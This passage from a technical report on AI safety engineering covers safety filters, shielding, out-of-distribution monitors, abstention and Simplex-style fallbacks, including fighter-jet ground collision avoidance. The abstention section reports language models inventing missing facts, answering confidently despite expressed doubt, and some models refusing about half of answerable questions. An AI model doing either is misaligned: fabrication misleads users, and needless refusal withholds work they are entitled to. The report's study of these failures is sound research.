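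A designer who cannot find h can use an emergency policy instead. Before each action, the software simulates the action followed by the emergency policy, and allows the action only if the simulation ends in a state where the system can safely stay. For the car, this means checking that it could still brake to a stop after the next command. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three versions of this method, called backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. The size of the safe set depends on the emergency policy. If that policy can only brake, the filter blocks commands that lead to situations a driver could escape by steering but not by braking.

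### Shielding and constrained training

Avoidance is harder in reinforcement learning, because the agent learns by trying actions, some of which may be unsafe. *Shielding* restricts which actions it can take. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues start from rules written in a formal logic, such as that a water tank must never overflow or run dry. The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment, with a finite number of states, that must cover everything the environment might do. A program combines the rules and the model into a game between the agent and the environment, and computes the states from which the agent can always follow the rules, whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks or replaces any action that could lead out of these states.

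If the model is right, the shield keeps the agent from breaking any rule, even at the start of training. But every detail added to the model multiplies the number of states, and the shield can fail if the environment does something the model leaves out.

*Constrained training* needs no such model. The designer assigns a cost cₜ to each violation, and the training procedure looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy

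E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ b

where b is a budget and γ, a number slightly below one, discounts later costs. This bounds the expected cost and does not forbid any individual violation. If the budget works out at one crash per 1,000 trips, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day can crash 100 times a day and stay within it. The agent also commits violations while learning what they cost. The method suits harms that add up and that people accept in small amounts, such as wear or delay. It is a poor way to protect a database that a company can lose only once.

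Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, tested a related method. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. When training only penalised toppling, the arm toppled a block in 36 percent of 50 runs. A filter called SQRL, which learns the expected risk of a violation and overrides actions above a threshold, reduced this to 28 percent. A stricter threshold reduced it to 22 percent, but the arm then left the task unfinished in 70 percent of runs. With a filter based on the safety value, the arm toppled a block in 20 percent of runs and finished the task in all the others. This is only one task, and the developers of the best-performing filter ran the comparison, but it shows how much the effect of a limit on average risk can depend on where the designer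 sets it.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Guarantee if the model is right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Dynamics, margin function, bound on disturbances | No failure from the safe set under any disturbance within the bound | Computation explodes beyond a few state variables |
| Control barrier function | Dynamics and a valid h | The system stays where h ≥ 0 | Finding h, which may protect only a small set |
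| Backup simulation | Dynamics and an emergency policy | The emergency policy can always still work | Refuses states that only a better manoeuvre could save |
| Shielding | Finite model and formal rules | No broken rule, even during training | The number of states multiplies with detail |
| Constrained training | A cost per violation and a budget | Expected cost within budget, if training succeeds | Allows individual violations |

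### Learning what can be undone

All five methods need someone to define failure. Some earlier researchers looked for a more general warning sign, that the agent could no longer return to an earlier state.

A robot that learns by trial and error normally needs a person to return it to its starting position after each attempt. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained one policy to do the task and a second to return the robot to the start. Before each action in an attempt, the software estimated how well the second policy could bring the robot back afterward. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the attempt ended and the second policy took over. Because the agent starts without information about which states are reversible, the team trained several estimators and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. In simulations, including one with a running robot near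 a cliff, the agent needed fewer manual resets than with ordinary training, but it still needed some because it learned which states were irreversible partly by entering them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, dealt with damage that the agent's reward does not mention. They compare the agent's current state x with a baseline state b, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and subtract a penalty from the reward:

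penalty = (1/N) Σ max(0, R(b, s) − R(x, s))

The sum runs over all N possible states s, and R(x, s) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the faster the agent can get from x to s. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state with the vase intact, so it is penalized for all of those states.

Some choices of the baseline b caused unexpected behaviour. If b is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent other people's irreversible actions, such as eating sushi from a conveyor belt. If b is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing from the beginning, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both problems in small grid worlds. But summing over all states is impractical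 in a large world, and the sum gives a vase and a speck of dust similar weight unless someone weights them differently. A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty.

### Safe sets learned from images

The first objection to safe sets is that real systems have too many state variables. Nakamura and colleagues address this by learning an approximation. They first train a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. They then train a classifier on images labelled safe or failed, and use its output as the margin function. A reinforcement learning program computes V using only the world model's predictions, so the real robot does not have to fail again. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state after each proposed action and substitutes a safer action if V is too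 low at that state.

The first test used a simulated car with only three state variables, so that the answer could be checked against an exact grid solution. Of 250 starting states from which the exact solution could keep the car safe, the policy learned from images kept it safe in 240, and a policy learned with access to the true state did so in 246. In the block-lifting task, the learned value became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they finished falling only at step 28.

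The team also tested the filter on a real robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. With a poorly trained controller, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, but about a quarter of the 15 runs still ended in a spill. The reduction is useful for a task like this, but the remaining failure rate is far above what aviation allows. The method also doesn't prove a bound on the failure rate, because V is only as accurate as the world model and the classifier.

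World models are also unreliable outside their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car that drives into a forbidden region the training data did not cover. The world model predicts that the car will jump out of the region to a safe place, so the filter detects no danger. The paper's remedy is to train several predictors and measure how much their predictions of an action's result differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the result as a failure, whatever the classifier outputs.

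In a simulated task of pulling the middle block out of a stack, the arm failed in 41 percent of 1,000 trials without a filter, 30 percent with the plain filter, and 20 percent with the filter that also accounted for uncertainty. Unfinished trials rose from 1 to 8 percent. Seo and colleagues say that their filter does not guarantee zero failures and that a prediction can be wrong even where the predictors agree.

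### Safe sets inside a language model

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the same mathematics to text. It treats each token a language model writes as one step of a moving system. The state is the list of numbers that represents the latest token at the model's 20th layer. The margin is 0.5 minus a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that the text so far is offensive. A small network learns to predict from the state how low the margin will fall before the answer ends.

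The network can work as an alarm or as a filter. As a filter, it leaves the internal state alone unless the predicted value drops below a threshold. The software then tries small random changes to the state and keeps the change that gives the highest predicted value.

On Llama2-7b, the more cautious of the two versions flagged 98.5 percent of the answers that turned out offensive, on average 7 to 10 tokens early, and correctly passed 75 percent of the others. A larger share of alarms are false when offensive answers are rare. On one test set, 14 percent of Llama2-7b's answers were offensive, and at that rate about three in five alarms would be false. This version was also tested as a filter on five open models, using prompts that had led to offensive answers. It made between 54 percent (Falcon-7B) and 85 percent (Qwen2-1.5B) of the answers inoffensive.

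The answers also became less coherent. In response to a prompt about how the reader would feel, the unfiltered model continued with a story about a child who had been raped. The filtered model produced a harmless but useless question about how the reader would feel as a "5000mm snowstorm".

The network predicts what the model will write without intervention, so a negative value means that the answer is heading for failure. It does not rule out that an intervention could prevent the failure, although the word "reachability" suggests otherwise. Karnik and Bansal grade the filtered answers with the same classifier that supplies the margin, so they do not show that a human reader would find the answers safer. They studied models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, assumed that the model always picks its most likely next token, and did not test attackers who adapt to the filter.

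### Harms that no one can write as a margin

Distance to a wall is easy to measure, but nobody has a formula for how close a system is to betraying a confidence or giving bad medical advice. A classifier for offensive language would pass a polite answer that recommends a fatal dose. If the margin function leaves out a harm, the safety value also leaves it out, even when it is computed exactly.

People can often recognise a failure they cannot define. Nakamura and colleagues had no equation for spilling sweets, so they labelled the images by hand. The set of failures can also change after training. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a filter that, while the robot is in use, accepts an image of a situation to avoid, so a new constraint does not require new training. For software agents, Pandya and colleagues measure the margin on outcomes, such as the money spent, rather than on the agent's wording. This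 catches a harmful purchase described in innocent language, but it needs a reliable simulator of those outcomes, and for many tasks nobody has built one.

These replies work when the harm is visible soon after the action and most people would label it the same way. They help much less when the harm appears months later or when the people affected disagree about whether it is harm. A penalty for lost options, like the one Krakovna and colleagues proposed, needs no list of harms, but it cannot distinguish a betrayed confidence from any other change that is equally hard to reverse. Against such harms, withholding the information or the tool protects better than estimating how close the system is to misusing it.

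### The price of caution

A filter can avoid every failure by refusing every action. One of the earlier methods that Karnik and Bansal tested came close to this, flagging all of Llama2-7b's offensive answers but also more than 99 percent of the harmless ones. Seo and colleagues found a milder case when they used a cruder measure of uncertainty that did not separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness. Failures fell slightly further, to 18 percent, but the arm left 28 percent of trials unfinished and succeeded less often than it did with no filter.

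Defenders of safety filters answer that particular filters are at fault for this much caution, since a filter with the exact safety value would intervene only at the boundary. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) traces much of the excess caution to the latent state. If a world model compresses a safe scene and a dangerous one into nearly the same numbers, the filter has to treat them alike, and a filter that must rarely miss a danger will block both.

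They tested this in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball and one block can appear in different places. They compared three filters, each with a classifier that gives every action a danger score. The classifiers used latent states from different sources: an ordinary world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate network trained only on those labels. To compare the filters fairly, they collected 598 actions known to be dangerous and set each filter's threshold at the 11th lowest score it gave them. By a standard statistical argument, a new dangerous action of the same kind then has at most a 2 percent chance of passing.

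| Filter reads | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 30% | 39% | 15% |
| World model trained partly on safety labels | 32% | 32% | 12% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 72% | 3% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of its goals, but 37 percent of all runs ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. With the separate network, those figures fell to 6 and 1 percent. In this maze, then, most of the lost performance came from a poor choice of the filter's inputs, and a better choice recovered it.

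The 2 percent guarantee is an average over all dangerous actions, so a filter can meet it and still miss many hazards of one kind, as the last column of the table shows. The ordinary world model's filter met the overall limit but missed 15 percent of the hazards the block caused, because the model's latent state had lost almost all information about the block's position. The guarantee also assumes that future actions resemble the random ones used to set the threshold, but a planner's actions do not. An assessor should therefore ask for the miss rate for each kind of hazard, measured on actions the real controller proposes, and the share of safe actions refused.

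## Detect when the system is outside its competence

The filters described above depend on accurate predictions, but their predictions are least reliable on inputs unlike the training data. A designer therefore needs a runtime monitor that detects when the model is outside its competence.

In older fields, such a monitor is often a sensor with a threshold. A boiler's pressure switch turns off the burner at a pressure that engineers derive from the strength of the steel, so the threshold has a physical meaning. Engineers also know how the sensor can fail, such as by drifting, sticking at one value or losing its connection. Many industrial sensors send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so a broken wire gives zero, which cannot be a real reading. But a sensor can still measure the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control-room light showed that a relief valve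 had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open, and the operators took more than two hours to realise it.

A monitor for a learned component also compares a number with a threshold, but the number has no physical unit. A confidence of 0.8 has meaning only in relation to the examples used to check the model, and retraining can change that meaning. The monitor also has no equivalent of the zero current, and when it fails, it may give an unfamiliar input the same score as a familiar one.

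### When to abstain

Chow's rule gives the point at which a model should decline to answer. It is named after C. K. Chow, an engineer who derived it for machines that read printed characters. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's answer to input x is wrong, c_e the cost of a wrong answer and c_a the cost of abstaining. A correct answer costs nothing. The expected cost of answering is p(x) · c_e, so the model should abstain when

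p(x) > c_a / c_e

If a hospital would accept up to 50 extra readings by a radiologist to avoid one wrong answer from the scan classifier, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 2 percent.

The harm done by abstaining can change during operation, as it did in the San Francisco power cut when Waymo's remote staff could no longer keep up with requests. The rule also requires the model's probabilities to be *calibrated*. The National Academies give the example of a component that predicts where a pedestrian might go next. When it gives a set of destinations a probability of 0.99, the pedestrian must go to one of them 99 percent of the time.

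Each threshold determines the model's *coverage*, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 scans and has a 1 percent chance of error on each of 800 scans, 10 percent on each of 150 and 40 percent on each of the remaining 50.

| Scans the model answers | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 43 | 4.3% |
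| All but the 50 least certain | 95% | 23 | 2.4% |
| Only the 800 most certain | 80% | 8 | 1.0% |

By passing 200 scans to radiologists, the hospital cuts the error rate by about three quarters. Abstention cannot easily remove the remaining eight errors, because the model is as confident about them as about the 792 correct answers. If a model were equally likely to be wrong at every level of confidence, abstention would reduce the number of answers without making them more accurate.

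The National Academies suggest that learned components might come closer to meeting safety standards if they could reliably measure their own uncertainty, because the system could then rely on them only when that uncertainty was low. This is plausible for moderate error rates, but confirming a rate of one in a billion by testing would again be impractical.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the outputs of almost any model into sets of possible answers with a known error rate. The developer keeps n labelled examples out of training and gives each one a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. To allow an error rate of α, the developer ranks these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. For a new input, the software keeps every answer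 whose score is at most q. Then

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and an α of 10 percent, q is the 900th lowest score. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900. The same argument gives the 2 percent limit in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, who set the threshold at position 11 out of 599.

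The system can act when the set contains one answer and abstain when it contains several or none. A clear scan might produce the set {healthy}, while a blurred one might produce {healthy, bleed}.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the examples and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent cases from an unchanging source satisfy it, but distribution shift violates it. If the hospital buys a scanner that produces noisier images, the correct answers may score higher than before. The sets could then omit the correct answer in 30 percent of cases, and nothing in the output would show it.

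Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average, as in the maze experiment. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, the sets could miss every bleed and still contain the correct answer 95 percent of the time. A developer with enough examples of bleeds can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for them. The National Academies also mention methods that adjust the calibration during operation. These can follow a gradual change, but they need the correct answers soon after the predictions, and they react only once errors have begun.

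### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model can be confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data, as Varshney and Alemzadeh warned, so engineers also use separate novelty detectors. Dietterich describes two common kinds. A distance-based detector measures how far a new input is from the nearest training example, and a density-based one estimates how probable the input would be among the training data. Neither helps much if it compares raw pixels, because shifting a photograph slightly changes nearly all of them. Detectors therefore usually compare internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from each image.

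These representations may leave out whatever makes an object new. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires. For example, a network that learned to find bleeds by their brightness may not represent the shape of the brain. A scan of a rare malformation with normal brightness would get almost the same representation as a healthy scan, and no threshold on distance could separate the two.

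Dietterich and a colleague trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then gave it images from the other four. Training had moved the network's representations of the known classes away from the centre of the representation space. Most of the new images stayed near the centre, but many landed among the known classes, where a novelty detector would miss them. Networks trained on far more varied images do better. Dietterich considers the detection methods mature, but says none can guarantee to detect all novelty.

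Engineers cannot measure in advance how many novel inputs a detector will miss. They can test it on unusual inputs held back from training, but the National Academies point out that the result is valid only if those inputs resemble the novel ones the system will meet later, which nobody can check before deployment. Engineers also usually want to train on the novel inputs they collect, after which those inputs are no longer novel to the system.

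A monitor of the operational domain has a better-defined task, because engineers can list the permitted roads, weather and lighting. They can also train it on conditions just outside the domain. However, the National Academies warn that a domain detector built on learned perception inherits the errors of that perception, as in the earlier example of the missed fog. Designers can avoid some of these errors by defining the domain in terms of things that simpler sensors can measure. Satellite positioning and a map can show whether a car is on a permitted motorway, and a clock can show whether it is night. This makes the monitor more like a pressure switch, but it does not detect a strange object on a permitted road in daylight.

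### Limits on learning a detector

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li et al., 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on whether a program can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. It defines detection as learnable if a single training method, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the best possible result for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given class.

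Detection is not learnable if the class contains all possible pairs of distributions, because the two distributions in a pair may overlap, and the same image could then come from either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can also be unlearnable when the distributions do not overlap. For one common type of neural network, detection in this case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little practical reassurance. The results are better when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a single detector to work everywhere.

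Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Even under this definition, detection is not always learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It becomes learnable if a gap of known width τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. A detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects familiar inputs less often as the training examples fill the familiar region.

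The gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs must exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and a network can close it by giving a new object the representation of a known one. However, these theorems require a detector to succeed on every distribution in a class, while a hospital needs it to work only on the inputs the hospital actually gets. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have favourable properties, which would explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice. An assessor should therefore ask which kinds of unfamiliar input a detector has been shown to catch, since no detector can catch every kind.

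### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is outside the operational domain, and a monitor catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 inputs, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
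|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9 percent) are real. Catching all 100 real cases would raise that share only to 2.0 percent. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent without missing more real cases.

Whether the monitor is still useful depends on what happens after an alarm. By Chow's rule, stopping after each alarm is worthwhile only if continuing outside the domain does more than about 54 times as much harm as a stop. That may be true of a car at speed, but stopping on 5 percent of inputs would make the car unusable. If a person reviews each alarm for one minute, finding the 95 real cases takes 85 hours, and reviewers who see more than 50 false alarms for each real one may stop paying attention.

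Combining several inputs can reduce false alarms. If a camera monitor must flag three frames in a row before it raises an alarm, and its errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 5 percent to about 0.01 percent. The monitor still catches 86 percent of real cases. In practice the gain is smaller, because a shadow that confuses the monitor in one frame usually confuses it in the next. The overall alarm rate can also be more informative than any single alarm. If a hospital replaces its scanner and every image becomes unfamiliar, the share of flagged scans jumps from about 5 to 95 percent, and staff can notice this within a day.

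### How well language models abstain

A language model has to recognise gaps in a question as well as gaps in its own knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not state the dog's weight. Other questions contain a false premise or have no known answer. The researchers also made solvable mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting necessary facts. A response counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

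The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but on a set of medical questions they hardly ever abstained when they should have. Larger models did little better than small ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. Reasoning models often made up the missing facts, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Instructions from the developer improved abstention only partly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are a better guide to the causes of the problem than to its present size.

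Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests reward guessing. A model that is 30 percent sure of an answer expects 0.3 points if it guesses and none if it admits that it does not know. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, guessing then pays only when

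p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

This is Chow's rule in another form. With t at 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when their two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to use this method. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives more direct evidence that rewards matter, reporting that training with right-or-wrong rewards can make a model's confidence less reliable. It proposes having the model state its confidence q and subtracting (q − 1)² from the reward if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 0.81 points at 90 percent confidence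 but only 0.01 at 10 percent. Models trained this way became more accurate and better calibrated.

Newer models abstain much better, though unevenly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge and calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the rest (about half of all questions). The best net score is 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which was released in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy.

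The scores published there imply that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent of the questions right and about 22 percent wrong, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the best net score, got about 59 percent right and about 5 percent wrong. Fable is better for a user who can easily check the answers. Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave wrong answers to only 4 percent of the questions it did not get right, but it is not among the top three net scores, which implies that it got fewer than half of all the questions right. A model can also get a low rate by rarely answering. On an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model had the lowest rate, 1 percent.

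A system can also abstain too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of the questions. The paper recommends that a model which declines should explain where the user can find reliable information. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six older open models explained the meaning of 33 percent of invented terms, but when asked directly whether a term existed, they said yes in only 16 percent of cases. Asking first whether something exists would therefore prevent some errors, but models that abstained often on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones.

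Most of these tests use questions with short factual answers. A good score on them is weak evidence that a coding agent will stop when it is unsure whether the table it is about to delete is a test copy.

### Hedging instead of abstaining

A system can often do something between acting normally and abstaining. The National Academies recommend that a system with imperfect perception combine more sensing with more cautious actions. The car in their example slows down for an unidentified object, and at night it could also turn up its headlights.

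The braking figures used earlier show how slowing down gives a car more time to identify an object. A car at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop, so if an unidentified object is 100 m ahead, the car has 2.5 seconds before it must either brake fully or commit to passing. If it instead slows gently to 10 m/s, at 2.5 m/s², it takes 4 seconds and travels 60 m. At the lower speed it needs only 15 m to stop, so it can travel another 25 m before it has to decide. It now has 6.5 seconds to identify the object, and can keep observing it until it is 15 m away instead of 50 m. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the car has been delayed by a few seconds.

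Software can also hedge. An assistant asked about a dog's medicine can ask for the dog's weight. Before deleting a table, a coding agent can count its rows and check when someone last used it. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can also leave out details it is unsure of, for example by giving a season instead of a date.

A system can tolerate more false alarms if its response to each one loses little time. A car could slow slightly on 5 percent of inputs, although it could not stop on all of them. But slowing on a motorway creates a risk from the traffic behind, and a car does not have time to slow slightly and look again if an object first appears 40 m ahead. This approach also cannot help when the model is confidently wrong, because then nothing prompts the system to look again.

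## Hand control to a simpler system or to a person

A car that slows down to get more sensor data still relies on the same perception system, which may be wrong. If extra caution is not enough, a simpler controller or a person has to take over. The designer must make sure that the handover happens early enough and that the replacement can do the job from the state the system is in at that point.

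### The Simplex architecture

The usual pattern for such a takeover is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance in which nobody has to prove that the main, high-performance controller is safe. The fallback controller is simple enough to verify, and may do no more than stop the system.

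Engineers need guarantees only for the monitor, the simple controller, and the sensors and actuators that these two use. The high-performance controller can therefore be a neural network of any size, and developers can retrain it without proving those guarantees again.

When the monitor must switch depends on what the simple controller can do. For a pole balancing upright, engineers can calculate the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the simple controller always brings the pole back to balance. The network may move the pole freely inside this region, but once the pole has left it, switching may no longer help. According to Nesti and colleagues, the classical calculation always gives a region inside the true one. If the model of the pole is right, errors in the calculation therefore make the monitor switch too early and never too late.

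Nesti and colleagues built monitors that hand control from a neural network to a simpler controller in two systems, a pole on a rotating arm and a small rover with a camera and a lidar. They had no equations covering everything the rover might hit, so its monitor enforced limits on speed and distance to obstacles. The simpler controller prevented failures in both systems. These are laboratory demonstrations, and neither monitor checks whether the network's input is unfamiliar.

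Switching between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. A designer can prevent rapid switching at the boundary by returning control to the network only when the system is well inside the safe region. The software around the network also creates risks, because it usually runs on Linux with large outside libraries that attackers can exploit, and its response times vary. Nesti and colleagues therefore put the network and the safety functions in two isolated virtual machines on one chip. If the network's output arrives late, the simple controller takes over, and breaking into the Linux side does not by itself give an attacker control of the brakes.

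### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still succeed. It should therefore switch as soon as the measured distance to the danger falls to the sum of three distances: how far the system could travel before the simple controller acts, how far that controller needs to recover, and the most by which the sensors could plausibly overstate the distance to the danger. The first distance must cover the full interval between checks, because a problem may begin just after a check, plus the time needed to detect the problem and switch.

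Suppose a fighter aircraft flies at 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive with its wings tilted. It loses 100 m of height every second. To recover, it has to roll its wings level and then pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

| What uses up height | Time | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the danger and switching | 0.5 s | 50 m |
| Rolling the wings level | 1.5 s | 150 m |
| Pulling out of the dive | 2.7 s | 140 m |
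| Error in the position and the terrain map | | 30 m |
| Total | | 370 m |

An automatic system should start the recovery at a measured height of 370 m. If the system instead warns a pilot who takes 2 seconds to react, the warning has to come at 570 m. Many dives are still intentional at that height, so a slower fallback produces more false alarms even if the sensors are equally good. The monitor also has to account for how well the fallback performs. If the aircraft carries a heavy load and can pull only 3 g, the last part of the manoeuvre takes about twice the height, and switching at 370 m is too late.

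### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this rule to real fighter jets. Unusually, the untrusted high-performance controller is the pilot, who can faint in a hard turn or may not notice the ground while concentrating on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flights of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

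The software predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its known performance and a digital map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, the software waits until the last moment when recovery is still possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In one case described by Lockheed Martin, a student lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre over Arizona. The system began the recovery, and the student regained consciousness and pulled up harder.

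Pilots who fly low on purpose would soon turn off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates its fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Acting at the last moment meets most of this requirement. In the example above, the system does not intervene above 370 m, and a conscious pilot has almost no reason to continue the dive below that. The pilot can also override the recovery.

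Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team flew 141 hours, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, before the system entered service in 2014. The final tests were over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Lockheed Martin now credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of the company's Israeli branch gives the same figures as a minimum. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and claims the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes.

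Both counts come from the developers, and they are close enough that one may be an older figure. Each save is fairly easy to verify, because the flight recorder shows an aircraft heading for the ground with no input from the pilot. An assessor would also want to know how often the system pulls up unnecessarily.

The US Navy's Super Hornet and Growler jets have had a system that only warns the pilot. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) notes that automatic recovery is especially useful when the pilot is incapacitated and cannot respond to a warning. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing the automatic version. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects the system to eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s and describes a related system that prevents collisions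 between aircraft.

Auto GCAS works under conditions that many learned systems lack. Engineers know the physics of an F-16 well enough to predict its path for several seconds, the ground does not move, and everyone agrees that hitting it is a failure. A single manoeuvre, wings level and pull up, is right in nearly every case, so the software does not have to determine why the pilot is diving. None of these conditions holds for a coding agent that is about to change a database. The effects of the change depend on other programs, whether it is a mistake may depend on what the user wanted, and the right recovery may be to stop, undo the change or finish it, depending on the circumstances.

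### Fallbacks for learned perception

A monitor that relies on the main controller's trained vision system can miss the same pedestrian. *Perception Simplex*, a design for self-driving cars, therefore adds an obstacle detector that uses lidar and geometry and no learned component. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe how this detector comes with a guarantee. It always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

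y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the detection program. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be.

This gives the car a maximum safe speed. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m, the detector is certain to detect an obstacle 1 m high from 80 m away, but one 0.5 m high only from 30 m. With the braking figures used earlier (5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s), a car can stop within 80 m from about 26 m/s, but within 30 m only from 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. The designer has to choose the lowest obstacle for which the car must always be able to stop, and that choice sets the speed limit. The detector only has to establish that something is there, not classify it, so an object whose classification changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle" and back would not have been a problem.

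Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and it stops even for some harmless obstacles beside the lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce these stops by letting the safety layer use the lane markings that the trained network detects. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores the rest. They tested the designs in a driving simulator, with faults that made the network miss a parked obstacle, and ran each combination 10 times.

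| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes finished |
|---|---|---|
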